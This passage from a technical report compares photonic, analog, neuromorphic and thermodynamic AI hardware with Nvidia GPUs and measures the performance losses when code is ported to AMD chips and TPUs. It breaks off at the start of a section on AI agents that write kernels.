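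The objection matters less for devices that multiply matrices themselves, as most photonic and analog in-memory designs do. These devices can start with today's models, however matrix multiplication came to dominate, but they don't fit those models completely. Analog memory holds fixed weights well, but in attention both Q and K change with every text, and rewriting memory cells is slow. Softmax and other steps would probably need digital circuits beside the analog ones.

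Researchers could separate a design's merit from its luck with hardware by comparing designs at an equal number of operations as well as an equal amount of time. If an unusual design beat the transformer per operation but lost per hour, the hardware would be holding it back, but if it lost on both counts, a better chip would not be enough. Both designs would need the same amount of tuning, which is difficult to arrange after years of work on transformers. Researchers could also search for the best design separately on several kinds of chip and check whether the same one wins on all of them.

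Some recent work comes close to such a search. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) covers 1,942 designs for small language models and finds that the best one changes with the limits of the hardware, especially in how many experts each token should use. *LLMForge* (2026) searches for designs suited to several different chips and allows some layers to skip attention. Both support the claim that hardware affects which design is best. But they mostly vary the dimensions of transformers, and neither includes a design built on a completely different operation. LLMForge's training runs also all used H100s.

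*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) offers some support for the view that the transformer prevailed on merit. It compares 20 proposed changes to the design and finds that most don't deliver their promised gains in models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The standard transformer is evidently hard to improve, at least with changes that already run on today's accelerators. The researchers retrained the unmodified model on Nvidia A100s to check whether the choice of chip had affected the results. They did not retrain the modified versions, because a second full run would have cost about as much as the first.

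## Laboratory tests of photonic, analog and neuromorphic computers

Engineers have built at least small working versions of photonic, analog in-memory and neuromorphic computers, and parts of thermodynamic computers, which draw random samples. They rarely publish prices and instead report energy efficiency, usually in trillions of operations per joule.

### Photonic processors

A photonic processor encodes inputs in the brightness or phase of light, passes the light through modulators set to the model's weights, and adds up the results with photodetectors. Memory and most other steps stay electronic, so converters have to turn digital numbers into voltages for the modulators and the detectors' signals back into numbers. Converters use a lot of energy, and noise makes every result slightly wrong. The software has to split large matrices into tiles that fit the device, and the model has to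 tolerate the errors.

The most capable published device is one that the American company Lightmatter described in Nature in 2025. According to Physics World, it has four photonic cores, each of which multiplies by a 128-by-128 matrix. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the device ran ResNet, the language transformer BERT and a program that plays Atari games without retraining, at accuracies approaching those of 32-bit digital arithmetic. Programmers can program it with PyTorch or TensorFlow.

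Lightmatter got this accuracy partly by giving each block of numbers a shared scale, much as GPUs do with 4-bit formats. It also amplifies the analog signal before converting it to digital. If a converter distinguishes 256 levels between −128 and 128, but nearly all results lie between −16 and 16, those results use only 32 of the levels. Amplifying the signal eightfold spreads them over all 256 but cuts off the few larger results.

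Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, which draws 700 watts, performs about 1.4 trillion per joule at its 16-bit peak. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ. Lightmatter's figure also covers only the processor and leaves out the two ordinary Intel processors in its servers.

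Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller device from Heidelberg in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. The chip has nine inputs and three outputs and is connected to PyTorch. A single multiplication of a matrix by a vector had an average error of 19%, and averaging four repeats reduced this to 11%. They therefore retrained their networks for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) with artificial noise added. The chip then recognised 98.1% of MNIST digits, but only 72.0% of a sample of 400 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

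The Heidelberg system would do 0.022 trillion operations per joule at its projected power of 2.5 watts. Meyer and colleagues put Nvidia's H200 at 5.65 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, but even half of it would be more than 100 times the Heidelberg result. Most of the Heidelberg system's energy goes to converters and amplifiers. A larger core would use them more efficiently, because an n-by-n core does n² multiplications at a time but needs only about 2n converters for its inputs and outputs. The 9-by-3 core does about two multiplications per converter, whereas a 128-by-128 core would do 64.

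Changing the weights is also slow. The Heidelberg chip takes 62 milliseconds to load a new set of 27 weights, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 212,000, so loading them all once would take at least eight minutes. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay to the control electronics, not the optics, and their system loads weights less often by running many inputs through each set. But both matrices in attention change with the input, so a photonic transformer needs to update both quickly.

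*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a photonic processor that ran the matrix operations of a small BERT model, including those inside attention, in 16-by-16 tiles. Its accuracy in sorting news articles was 0.905, compared with 0.930 for the electronic version. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a design that encodes both inputs in the same optical unit, so neither has to stay fixed.

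Lightmatter now concentrates on using light to connect chips. It calls its photonic processor a preview of what may come and says the problem to solve today is linking millions of chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that the company's recent products are overwhelmingly for interconnection, although Lightmatter had raised $850 million by October 2025. These products make clusters of GPUs work better, so customers can benefit from them without leaving CUDA.

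### Analog in-memory chips

IBM's analog in-memory chips store weights in phase-change memory. Heat switches the memory material between a glassy and a crystalline state, which changes its conductance. The chips can't set this conductance exactly, and it drifts afterwards. They also need converters between analog and digital signals, so programmers face much the same errors as with photonic chips.

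IBM's best-known recent chip, described in 2023, has 64 cores and classified 92.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The same year, another IBM team ran a speech-recognition model with 45 million weights across five chips of a different design. Meyer and colleagues put analog electronic accelerators at 1.74 to 9.34 trillion operations per joule, depending on the task, so the best of them exceed the H200 figure. Capacity is the larger problem. Each core of the 64-core chip stores a 256-by-256 matrix, so the whole chip holds about 4.2 million weights. A language model with 8 billion weights would fill about 1,900 such chips.

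AIHWKIT, IBM's Python library for these devices, takes an ordinary digital network and a description of the analog hardware, then simulates the hardware's noise, limited range and drift while the network trains. *CiMBA* (2025) applies it to a network that reads DNA sequences. The network trained for 29 epochs with ordinary arithmetic, then for five more after conversion to the analog version. A company with a trained model could therefore keep most of its work, but would need the training data and GPU time to finish the conversion.

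Retraining every weight of a large language model takes a lot of computation. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) instead uses adapters, small added matrices, to make a model tolerate noise. An adapter made from two 4,096-by-8 matrices has about 65,000 weights, for example, compared with 16.8 million in a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. In a simulation of the noise expected from phase-change memory, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 76.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, while the digital model scored 78.9%. The simulation left out drift, and the score fell to 67.7% under a heavier noise setting of 6.7%.

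Losing 2.7 percentage points is a serious drawback if a developer could get a better score from a GPU. Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train transformers for analog chips with a method that targets errors in attention. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that most tests of analog computing have used small networks. The language models in the studies it reviews had only 1 to 3 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

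### Microsoft's analog optical computer

Microsoft's researchers avoided most of the conversions by choosing a different kind of model. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, describe a machine in which 16 tiny lights shine through a panel that holds the weights and onto 16 detectors. Analog circuits apply the remaining steps and send the result back to the lights. Each loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the signals circulate until they settle. In simplified form, each loop computes

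sₜ₊₁ = αsₜ + βW tanh(sₜ) + b + x,

where s is the machine's state, W the matrix of weights, x the input and b a trained constant, while α and β set the strength of the first two terms. A network that runs this way, called an equilibrium model, gives its answer once s stops changing. Noise in one loop does little harm, because the next loops pull the state back towards the same answer. The weights also stay in place, so the machine doesn't spend time fetching them.

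The optical hardware used by Kalinin and colleagues holds 256 weights. By running 16 small models one after another, they reached 4,096 weights and about 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97% for a conventional digital network of the same size. But a digital layer first reduced each image from 784 numbers to 16. In the 256-weight version, this layer and the output layer contain about 12,700 weights, so light did only about 15% of the multiplications, even counting the nine loops that the machine typically needs.

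Kalinin and colleagues project that a future machine with 100 million weights, 25 optical modules and components running at 2 gigahertz would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, more than 100 times as many as a leading GPU. To get there, the existing machine would have to grow by a factor of about 390,000 and run its loop 40 times as fast. Reading the answer is also slow at present. The state settles in about 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers sampled it for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise.

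A programmer trains the model on a digital simulation of the machine and then transfers the weights. The transferred weights worked without further calibration. Because of the loops, the simulation takes about nine times as long to run as an equivalent ordinary network. Existing transformers don't have this form, so their developers would have to design and train replacements. Kalinin and colleagues cite recent language models with billions of weights that reuse their layers in a loop, which suggests the idea could work at a useful size, but nobody has run one on this hardware.

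### A language model on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip with digital circuits. It has 120 small cores that store their weights and states locally and send messages only when a value isn't zero. It saves the most energy on sparse models, in which many weights or signals are zero, so it is poorly suited to standard transformers.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, used a language model without ordinary matrix multiplication. Every weight in a given matrix is either zero or plus or minus a single constant, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero. A fixed-size state replaces attention. The model has 370 million weights in 24 blocks, and each block filled one chip.

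They compared it with models running on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small GPU computer for robots and similar devices, and on an H100. The table gives the best result for each at text lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens, for one user at a time:

| Model and hardware | Writing (tokens per second) | Energy per token written | Reading (tokens per second) | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
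| Model without matrix multiplication, 24 Loihi 2 chips | 41.5 | 0.41 J | 6,632 | 0.0037 J |
| Qwen transformer, Jetson | 15.4 | 0.79 J | 3,861 | 0.0044 J |
| Transformer of equal size, H100 | 22.9 | 5.5 J | 60,500 | 0.0038 J |
| Model without matrix multiplication, H100 | 13.5 | 9.8 J | 84,600 | 0.0009 J |

Loihi 2 looks excellent at generating text, but generating text for one user leaves most of a large GPU idle. When reading a prompt, the H100 ran the same model 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy per token. A data centre that serves many users at once would probably get results closer to these. Loihi 2's advantage is therefore most credible in devices with a single user, such as robots or phones.

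The models also differed in quality. The Qwen transformer, with 500 million weights, averaged 51.1% on six language tests, compared with 39.8% for the model that Abreu and colleagues prepared for Loihi 2. They think better training would close much of this gap, since a transformer trained the same way as their model scored only 41.1%.

To get this far, the researchers rewrote the model in simple PyTorch operations, converted it to whole-number arithmetic and wrote microcode, the chip's low-level instructions, for each type of neuron. Loihi 2 has no built-in square root, so they approximated it with a table and repeated corrections. The layers that translate between words and numbers did not run on the chips, and one of them would need about seven more chips. Intel makes its Loihi software available to members of its research community, a much smaller group than CUDA's users.

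The experiment also gives a reason to distrust projections from small prototypes. The team estimated from a test of one chip that the full model would use 0.059 joules per generated token. When they ran it on 24 chips, it used 0.405 joules, nearly seven times the estimate.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip with memory beside its arithmetic units, as closer to production. The paper reports that NorthPole has up to five times the energy efficiency of an H100, but on vision models.

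### Thermodynamic computers

Extropic, an American start-up, builds circuits whose output wanders randomly between 0 and 1. A control voltage sets how much time each circuit, or p-bit, spends in either state. When engineers connect many p-bits, each one's probability depends on its neighbours. With the two states written as −1 and 1, the rule is

P(xᵢ = 1) = σ(2β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

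J holds the strengths of the connections, h holds a bias for each p-bit, and β controls how random the result is. With β at 0.5, a p-bit with no bias and two neighbours, each connected at strength 1, will be at 1 about 88% of the time if both neighbours are at 1. If the neighbours are in opposite states, the chance is 50%. After many updates, the array produces a random sample from a distribution the connections define. Training adjusts the connections until the samples resemble real data.

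This operation can't replace matrix multiplication, so Extropic also needed a new model. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) chained several sampling networks, each of which removes some noise from an image. They estimate that a device running this chain could match GPU models on small black-and-white pictures of clothing while using about 10,000 times less energy per picture.

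The estimate combines measurements of a random-number circuit with physical models and a simulation run on GPUs. The saving was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, a harder task. For that task, Jelinčič and colleagues combined the sampling model with an ordinary neural network and matched a purely neural model with roughly a tenth of the energy. The neural network still had to run on conventional hardware, so its energy use limited the total saving.

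Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* lists two products from 2025: a prototype chip that samples simple distributions and a board that connects such chips to an ordinary processor. In *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025), Extropic invites programmers to develop algorithms on thrml, a free simulator, before production chips exist. Anyone with a GPU can do this, but a simulation can't show how a large array of real p-bits will behave.

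Diffusion-based image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, are a natural starting point for fast sampling hardware because they already need random samples. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) argues that existing diffusion models use very simple random steps because of the hardware they run on, and that fast sampling hardware would make more informative steps worthwhile. This is an example of the hardware lottery, but only a trained model that outperforms today's models on a useful task would prove that the alternative was worth having.

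### How much of today's AI each device can run

The devices that promise the largest gains tend to have the least use for existing models:

| Device | Existing models | How a programmer uses it | Trillion operations per joule, or energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Run unchanged | PyTorch or TensorFlow | 0.8, processor only |
| Heidelberg photonic chip | Run after retraining for noise | PyTorch | 0.022, with projected power |
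| Analog in-memory chips | Run after retraining for noise | AIHWKIT for IBM's devices | 1.74 to 9.34 |
| Microsoft's optical computer | Do not run | New equilibrium model, trained on a simulation | 500, projected |
| Loihi 2 | Do not run | New language model and custom microcode | Half the energy of a small GPU, one user |
| Extropic's design | Do not run | New sampling model, on a simulator | 10,000-fold saving, mostly simulated |

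In the published work, Loihi 2 does not run a standard transformer. Somebody could probably make it run one with enough effort, but the chip would lose most of its advantage.

Part of this pattern comes from how the results were measured, since Lightmatter had to report what a large working processor did, while Microsoft and Extropic could project from tiny ones. There is also a physical reason. A device that runs ordinary models has to exchange digital numbers with the rest of the computer at almost every layer, whereas Microsoft's device saves energy by keeping signals analog through many steps.

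### Whether software is the obstacle

The current obstacle for photonic processors is the hardware rather than the software. Lightmatter's chip already works with PyTorch and runs existing models, but its top speed is about a fifteenth of an H100's. If both chips ran equally close to their peaks, Lightmatter's would have to sell for less than a fifteenth of the H100's price to match it on price per unit of speed. That seems unlikely, because Lightmatter's chip contains 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components, compared with the H100's 80 billion transistors.

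Software limits analog in-memory chips, but capacity and accuracy limit them more. Retraining models to tolerate noise is routine enough that software would probably not hold back a chip that stored billions of weights reliably. Loihi 2 and Extropic's design lack a competitive model, which work on kernels cannot supply, and neither has hardware that has shown an advantage at the scale of a data centre.

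Lock-in may still have contributed indirectly. Investors who doubt that customers will leave CUDA have less reason to pay for better prototypes, and a first prototype competes with a product that Nvidia has refined over many generations. But a lack of investment can't be the whole explanation, because Lightmatter raised a large sum and then put its effort into connecting other companies' chips.

None of these devices has proven superior on compute per dollar. The publications give no prices, and nearly all the results are for running models that were trained on GPUs. The lithium niobate processor is a partial exception, but it learned only XOR, a logical function of two inputs. Kerem Çamsarı's group built a computer with a million p-bits, and he co-founded a company to sell such hardware. He says in UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* that the real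 question is whether it can beat conventional machines on cost and speed at suitable tasks.

Energy savings alone may not make computing much cheaper. If a GPU costs $30,000 and draws 700 watts for four years, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $2,000. A device with the same price and speed that used no energy would raise compute per dollar by only about 7%, before counting savings on cooling and power equipment. For a large gain, it would also have to do far more work for its purchase price or let a company with a fixed power supply run many more chips.

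## Measured losses when code leaves Nvidia chips

Developers have run the same code on Nvidia's chips, AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and the results show how much performance a buyer loses by moving AI software away from Nvidia. They give a rough idea of one term in the switching rule, the fraction of a chip's full performance that ported software reaches. Photonic and analog devices are too immature to provide this evidence.

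### One function at a time

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested how well the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and Google's JAX work on different chips. Two of them, Hooker and Neil Thompson, had already argued that specialised hardware divides computing into winners and losers.

The researchers tested single functions, such as one that sorts numbers, instead of whole models. They ranked each framework's functions by how often programmers used them in a large public collection of Python files. They then took the 20 most common and five at random from each tenth of the ranking, which left 63 to 65 per framework after some exclusions. They ran the framework's own tests for each function on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

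| Framework | GPU: failed some tests | GPU: failed completely | TPU: failed some tests | TPU: failed completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 8% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| PyTorch | 3% | 5% | 27% | 17% |
| JAX | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

On the TPU, 28 of the 63 PyTorch functions failed at least partly. The 20 most common functions failed about as often as the rest, so neglect of rare functions does not explain the failures. Functions often failed because nobody had written a kernel for the operation or because the device lacked a number format that the test used. About a fifth of the TensorFlow and PyTorch failures on the TPU came from rounding, because its 16-bit format was less precise than the test required, though a neural network might tolerate the lower precision.

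All three frameworks ran on the same kind of TPU, but 44% of PyTorch's functions failed there, compared with 3% of JAX's. Google built JAX around XLA, the compiler that produces code for TPUs, while PyTorch used XLA through a separate add-on library. Most of PyTorch's failures therefore probably came from its connection to XLA rather than from the chip.

Of the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both the Nvidia GPU and the TPU, 35 took more than ten times as long on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. In JAX, by contrast, 56 of 61 functions ran faster on the TPU.

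These timings exaggerate what a company would lose in practice. The tests were very short, so fixed overhead, such as compiling code and moving data to the chip, took up most of the time in many of them. If a program spends half a second compiling a step that takes a millisecond, a single run looks 500 times slower, but over a million runs compiling adds only 0.05% to the total time. The slowdown was much smaller for a longer test, a PyTorch convolution that took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU.

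Mince and colleagues also measured the failure rates using old software, PyTorch 1.12 from 2022. Google has since started TorchTPU, a project to connect PyTorch to its chips more directly. Newer hardware alone made little difference, since the failure rates on Nvidia's A100 were almost the same as on the older T4.

### AMD's speed on paper and in use

AMD's GPUs resemble Nvidia's much more than TPUs do, so porting code to them should be easier. The most detailed public comparisons come from SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells newsletter subscriptions and models of the chip market. It has ties to companies with a stake in the results. SemiAnalysis reports in *AgentX industry impact* that it has worked with AMD's software developers for several years, so its later tests partly measure the effects of its own advice. Some of the cloud companies that lent it machines make their money by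 renting out GPUs. But it publishes much of its test code, so others can check the results.

Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing AMD's MI300X for training. For 16-bit matrix multiplications of the sizes that Meta used to train a Llama model, they measured:

| Chip | Advertised (trillion operations per second) | Delivered | Share of peak |
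|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | About 720 | 73% |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | About 620 | 47% |

The AMD chip was 14% slower than the H100 in use, although its theoretical peak speed was 32% higher. If it had reached the same share of its peak as the H100, it would have delivered about 950 trillion operations per second. It actually delivered about a third less than that. With 8-bit numbers, it was 22% slower than the H100.

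AMD got even these results only with a custom software build, which one of its engineers had written and which took about five hours to install. Patel and colleagues ran Nvidia's chips on the public release. AMD's public software was slower than the custom build and had bugs. Two PyTorch commands for the same matrix multiplication ran at different speeds, because one called AMD's newer library and the other called an older one that AMD had not tuned for the chip. For a couple of months in 2024, part of the attention calculation ran at less than 20 trillion operations per second, and nobody at AMD noticed until a user filed a bug report. AMD fixed another attention bug internally in May, but the fix did not reach the public software until October.

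Tuning was also slow on AMD chips. Nvidia's library usually picks a suitable kernel by itself, but AMD's often picked a bad one, so users had to run a search that took one to two hours. They had to repeat the search after even small code changes, which is a serious nuisance for researchers who try many versions of a model.

A few days before publication, AMD supplied an unfinished development build of its software. With it, the MI300X trained two versions of Llama faster than the H100 and H200 did in 16-bit arithmetic. An MI300X cluster was cheaper to own than an Nvidia cluster, but it did less training per dollar on public software and more on the development build. The chips were the same in both tests, so the change came from the software.

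Some of AMD's losses come from a hardware difference that even a perfect communication library could not remove. The eight MI300X chips in a server are wired directly to each other, so any two can exchange only 64 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's switches let any pair use the full 450 gigabytes per second.

### What AMD fixed

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, arranged a call with SemiAnalysis within hours of the article. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) reports that by April 2025 AMD had added the MI300X to PyTorch's automated tests, which had not included it before. AMD still passed only 77% of one set of tests for PyTorch's compiler, compared with more than 90% for Nvidia.

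AMD did better at running trained models than at training them, though its ranking against Nvidia again depended on the software. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compared AMD's MI325X with Nvidia's H200 on Llama's 405-billion-weight model. The MI325X generally outperformed the H200 when both used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. When the H200 used Nvidia's own serving program, it was up to 1.5 times as fast as the MI325X.

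Chen and colleagues also found a disadvantage of less popular chips that is unrelated to code. More than a hundred cloud companies rented out Nvidia GPUs for short periods, but only a handful rented out AMD's. The lack of competition raised AMD rental prices so much that Nvidia GPUs always gave short-term renters more performance per dollar.

By February 2026 AMD had nearly caught up on some tasks. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that AMD's engineers almost doubled the speed of one DeepSeek model on the MI355X in under two months through software changes alone. With 8-bit numbers and the same open-source serving program, the MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200. But large AI companies combine three techniques: using 4-bit numbers, processing prompts and generating answers on separate groups of chips, and spreading a model's experts over many chips. Each technique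 worked reasonably well by itself on AMD's chips, but the combination was much slower than on Nvidia's.

Some faults affected the answers as well as the speed, so a buyer who compared only tokens per second would miss part of the loss. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes a fault that made a DeepSeek model produce fluent but wrong text and score zero on a school mathematics test. AMD fixed it in June 2026. In a related setup, the model still scored about 80% when it handled 64 requests at once, compared with 94% at other loads.

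The comparisons from summer 2026 gave widely different results. In Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026), a study made with a partner, the MI355X ran 30% and 27% faster than the B200 on two of three models and 14% slower on the third. Signal65 also found that the AMD chip's average rental price was about 40% lower, so even on the third model it would do about 1.4 times as much work per dollar.

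SemiAnalysis got less favourable results with AgentX, a benchmark that replays real sessions of AI coding agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced the benchmark in *AgentX*. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, Nvidia's chips were up to five times cheaper per token at one response speed. The results were much closer in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*. The MI355X matched a B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar until 21 August, when software improvements from Nvidia and the company Inferact put the B200 ahead. The MI355X did better with AMD's own serving program, but most AI laboratories don't want to use it in production.

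AMD launched the MI300X in late 2023 and needed more than two years and a newer chip to become competitive on the simpler serving tasks. Some of that delay was avoidable, because AMD had given its programmers few machines to test on. A new computing paradigm would start further behind, since AMD's chips already resembled Nvidia's and ran PyTorch. But AMD's advantage on paper was only about a third, so losing about a third of its potential was enough to erase it. A device with a tenfold advantage would still be 6.5 times as good after the same proportional loss.

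### Tools that carry code across

Programmers can port CUDA code by translating it, by running it through a substitute for Nvidia's software, or by rewriting it in a language that several chips support.

AMD's HIPify translates CUDA source code into HIP, a language AMD designed to resemble CUDA closely, so much of the work is renaming. For example, the command `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory, becomes `hipMalloc`, and calls to Nvidia's libraries become calls to AMD's. HIPify can't translate sections written directly in PTX, Nvidia's intermediate language, and it doesn't retune the code. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips up to the MI355X use groups of 64. CUDA code that launches 32 threads to share a task would leave half of an AMD group idle until somebody reorganised the kernel.

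AMD has built many of its libraries by copying Nvidia's open-source ones and running them through HIPify. Patel and colleagues criticised this approach in 2024 because it leaves AMD following a competitor's designs. Whenever Nvidia changes the original, AMD's engineers have to merge and retune the changes or let their copy fall behind.

SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, has a compiler that turns CUDA source, including sections in PTX, into programs for AMD GPUs. A company can then keep one set of files for both Nvidia and AMD chips. ZLUDA works without the source. It replaces Nvidia's driver, finds the PTX inside a compiled program and translates it for the chip in the computer. It can't translate kernels that a company has shipped only as Nvidia binaries.

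Both tools need substitutes for closed Nvidia libraries such as cuBLAS, and they lose speed on the most finely tuned kernels. A kernel for a recent Nvidia GPU may use one instruction to fetch a block of a matrix and another to multiply it. If the other chip handles blocks of a different shape, the translator has to replace each instruction with several smaller ones and rearrange the data between them. The program still gives the right answer, but the original programmer's timing of the instructions no longer works.

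ZLUDA is the most exposed to the reverse-engineering clause in Nvidia's licence, because the PTX it translates usually comes from Nvidia's compiler. HIPify and SCALE are safer, since they start from the developer's own source code. Copying the names of CUDA's commands raises a separate copyright question. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of Java's command names and structure was fair use, which helps makers of compatible software but doesn't release anyone from a licence they have accepted. Legal doubt can stop a project even without a lawsuit. AMD paid for work on ZLUDA for about two years, then ended the funding, and in 2024 it had the developer withdraw code he had published from that period.

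Triton, a kernel language that OpenAI released in 2021, avoids translation because it is not specific to CUDA. A programmer describes operations on tiles of a matrix in Python, and the compiler decides how to divide each tile among threads. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports that the same Triton attention code performed comparably to the chipmakers' own libraries on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250.

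This required autotuning, the same kind of timed search that PyTorch's compiler runs. Five tile heights, five widths, four depths and three ways of grouping threads make 300 versions to test. At two seconds each, the search takes ten minutes for one matrix size, and an AI model uses many sizes. Because of this overhead, few developers use autotuning fully, so Triton code often runs slower on a second chip than it could. *tritonBLAS* (2025) replaces the search with a mathematical model of the MI300X that calculates good settings. This is faster for the user, but somebody has to work out the mathematical model for each new chip.

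XLA starts from a description of the whole model instead of one kernel, so it can merge neighbouring operations and keep intermediate results in fast memory. A chipmaker that connects its device to XLA also gains access to every JAX program. But XLA normally compiles for fixed matrix sizes and must compile again if the length of a text changes, which Mince and colleagues named as one cause of the slowdowns they measured. To avoid recompiling, programmers often pad texts to a few standard lengths. If a text of 600 tokens is padded to 1,024, about 41% of the positions are padding.

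Triton and XLA would be the most useful of these tools for a new computing paradigm because they describe what to calculate with fewer assumptions about the chip. Neither has a standard way to specify that a multiplication may be slightly noisy or that changing the weights is slow, and a programmer for an analog device would need to control both.

### Engineers

Nvidia reported 5.9 million developers using CUDA and its other software tools in its annual report for the financial year that ended in January 2025. SemiAnalysis puts the number of outside developers on CUDA at 4 million. These figures are a poor measure of how hard it is to switch chips, because they don't separate people who write kernels from people who use a program that calls them. Someone who works only in PyTorch needs little retraining to move to another chip that supports PyTorch well.

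Shan and colleagues found that five or six engineers wrote most of MoRI, AMD's new library for communication between chips, and were also responsible for an ambitious list of improvements due in late 2026. A newcomer may therefore need only a few excellent specialists for the difficult work, but it has to compete with Nvidia to hire them. According to Patel and colleagues, AMD paid its AI software engineers much less than Nvidia did in 2025. Some engineers who turned AMD down also said the work felt like copying features Nvidia had built two years earlier.

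Two hundred specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $200 million a year. Few start-ups could afford that, but a company that spends billions on chips could. The specialists also need hardware. In 2024 AMD's team for chip-to-chip communication software had regular access to fewer than 32 MI300X chips, while Nvidia's equivalent team could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s. Chen and colleagues report that in one quarter in early 2025 AMD spent about $13 million on computing for its own developers and $749 million on buying back its shares. Some of the apparent shortage of skill therefore resulted from how companies chose to spend their money.

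Teaching has strengthened Nvidia's position over a longer period. Nvidia has donated GPUs to university laboratories since at least 2014, and its annual conference offers more than 500 sessions for developers. A widely used GPU programming textbook, by former Nvidia chief scientist David Kirk and Wen-mei Hwu, teaches through CUDA. Google similarly lent TPUs to researchers for free, and volunteers used them to train GPT-J, an open language model.

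Outside developers matter most for new ideas. FlashAttention and Mamba came with kernels for CUDA, and AMD's engineers had to write the ROCm version of Mamba. AMD took several quarters to offer its own optimised version of FlashAttention. FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that generates fast kernels for unusual forms of attention, worked on Nvidia's chips in August 2024 but became usable on AMD's only around the end of the year. A researcher who wants the latest methods therefore has a reason to stay on Nvidia's chips, even if older models run equally well elsewhere.

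### Costs that return

A company pays some porting costs once and others repeatedly:

| Work | When the cost returns |
|---|---|
| Translating old code, connecting the chip to PyTorch, training engineers | Mostly once |
| Tuning kernels for new instructions, memory sizes and number formats | With each chip generation |
| Writing kernels for new kinds of attention and other new operations | With each major change in model design |
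| Testing, fixing bugs and merging updates to shared software | Continuously |

AMD has to rewrite many of its existing kernels for the MI455X because the chip's instruction set differs completely from the MI355X's. Shan and colleagues counted well over a hundred proposed changes to two of AMD's kernel libraries to support the new chip, and about a quarter of those closed without AMD adopting them. PyTorch added basic support in July 2026, but without automated tests on the chip. Once AMD has rewritten its kernels, later ports from CUDA should be easier, since the MI455X runs threads in groups of 32 and fetches blocks of data the way Nvidia's chips do. Nvidia has less to redo for its next generation, Rubin, because Rubin's instruction set is very similar to Blackwell's.

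Nvidia's customers face recurring costs too. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H100, ran earlier models well for years but perform poorly on Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, because nobody has written kernels tuned to run it on Hopper. Owners of Hopper chips may have to pay for more tuning or buy newer chips even if they stay on CUDA.

Other losses disappear after a single software fix. AMD's ROCm software lacked a command for copying many pieces of data between the GPU and ordinary memory in one batch, so vLLM copied them one at a time. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, this made it very inefficient to keep parts of long conversations in ordinary memory. AMD added the command in ROCm 7.14.

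Recurring costs reduce a buyer's savings every year. If a new chip saves $30 million a year but needs $20 million a year of extra tuning and testing, only $10 million a year is left to repay the original port. A $50 million port then takes five years to pay off instead of less than two. The makers of a new kind of device could reduce the recurring costs by keeping the same instructions and number formats across generations, but early prototypes tend to change quickly, so the first customers might have to port the same model several times.

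## AI agents that write and port kernels

A company that switches away from Nvidia's chips has to keep paying a small group of specialists to write and tune kernels. AI agents can now do part of this work. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a compiler, and use the results to decide what to do next. If agents could port a company's software in a few days, lock-in would be much weaker, perhaps even for new kinds of device. But the evidence so far comes almost entirely from GPUs and similar chips.

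### Write, compile, test, time, revise

An agent usually starts with a function written in PyTorch and a description of the target chip. It then works in a loop:

1. It writes a kernel that should compute the same function.
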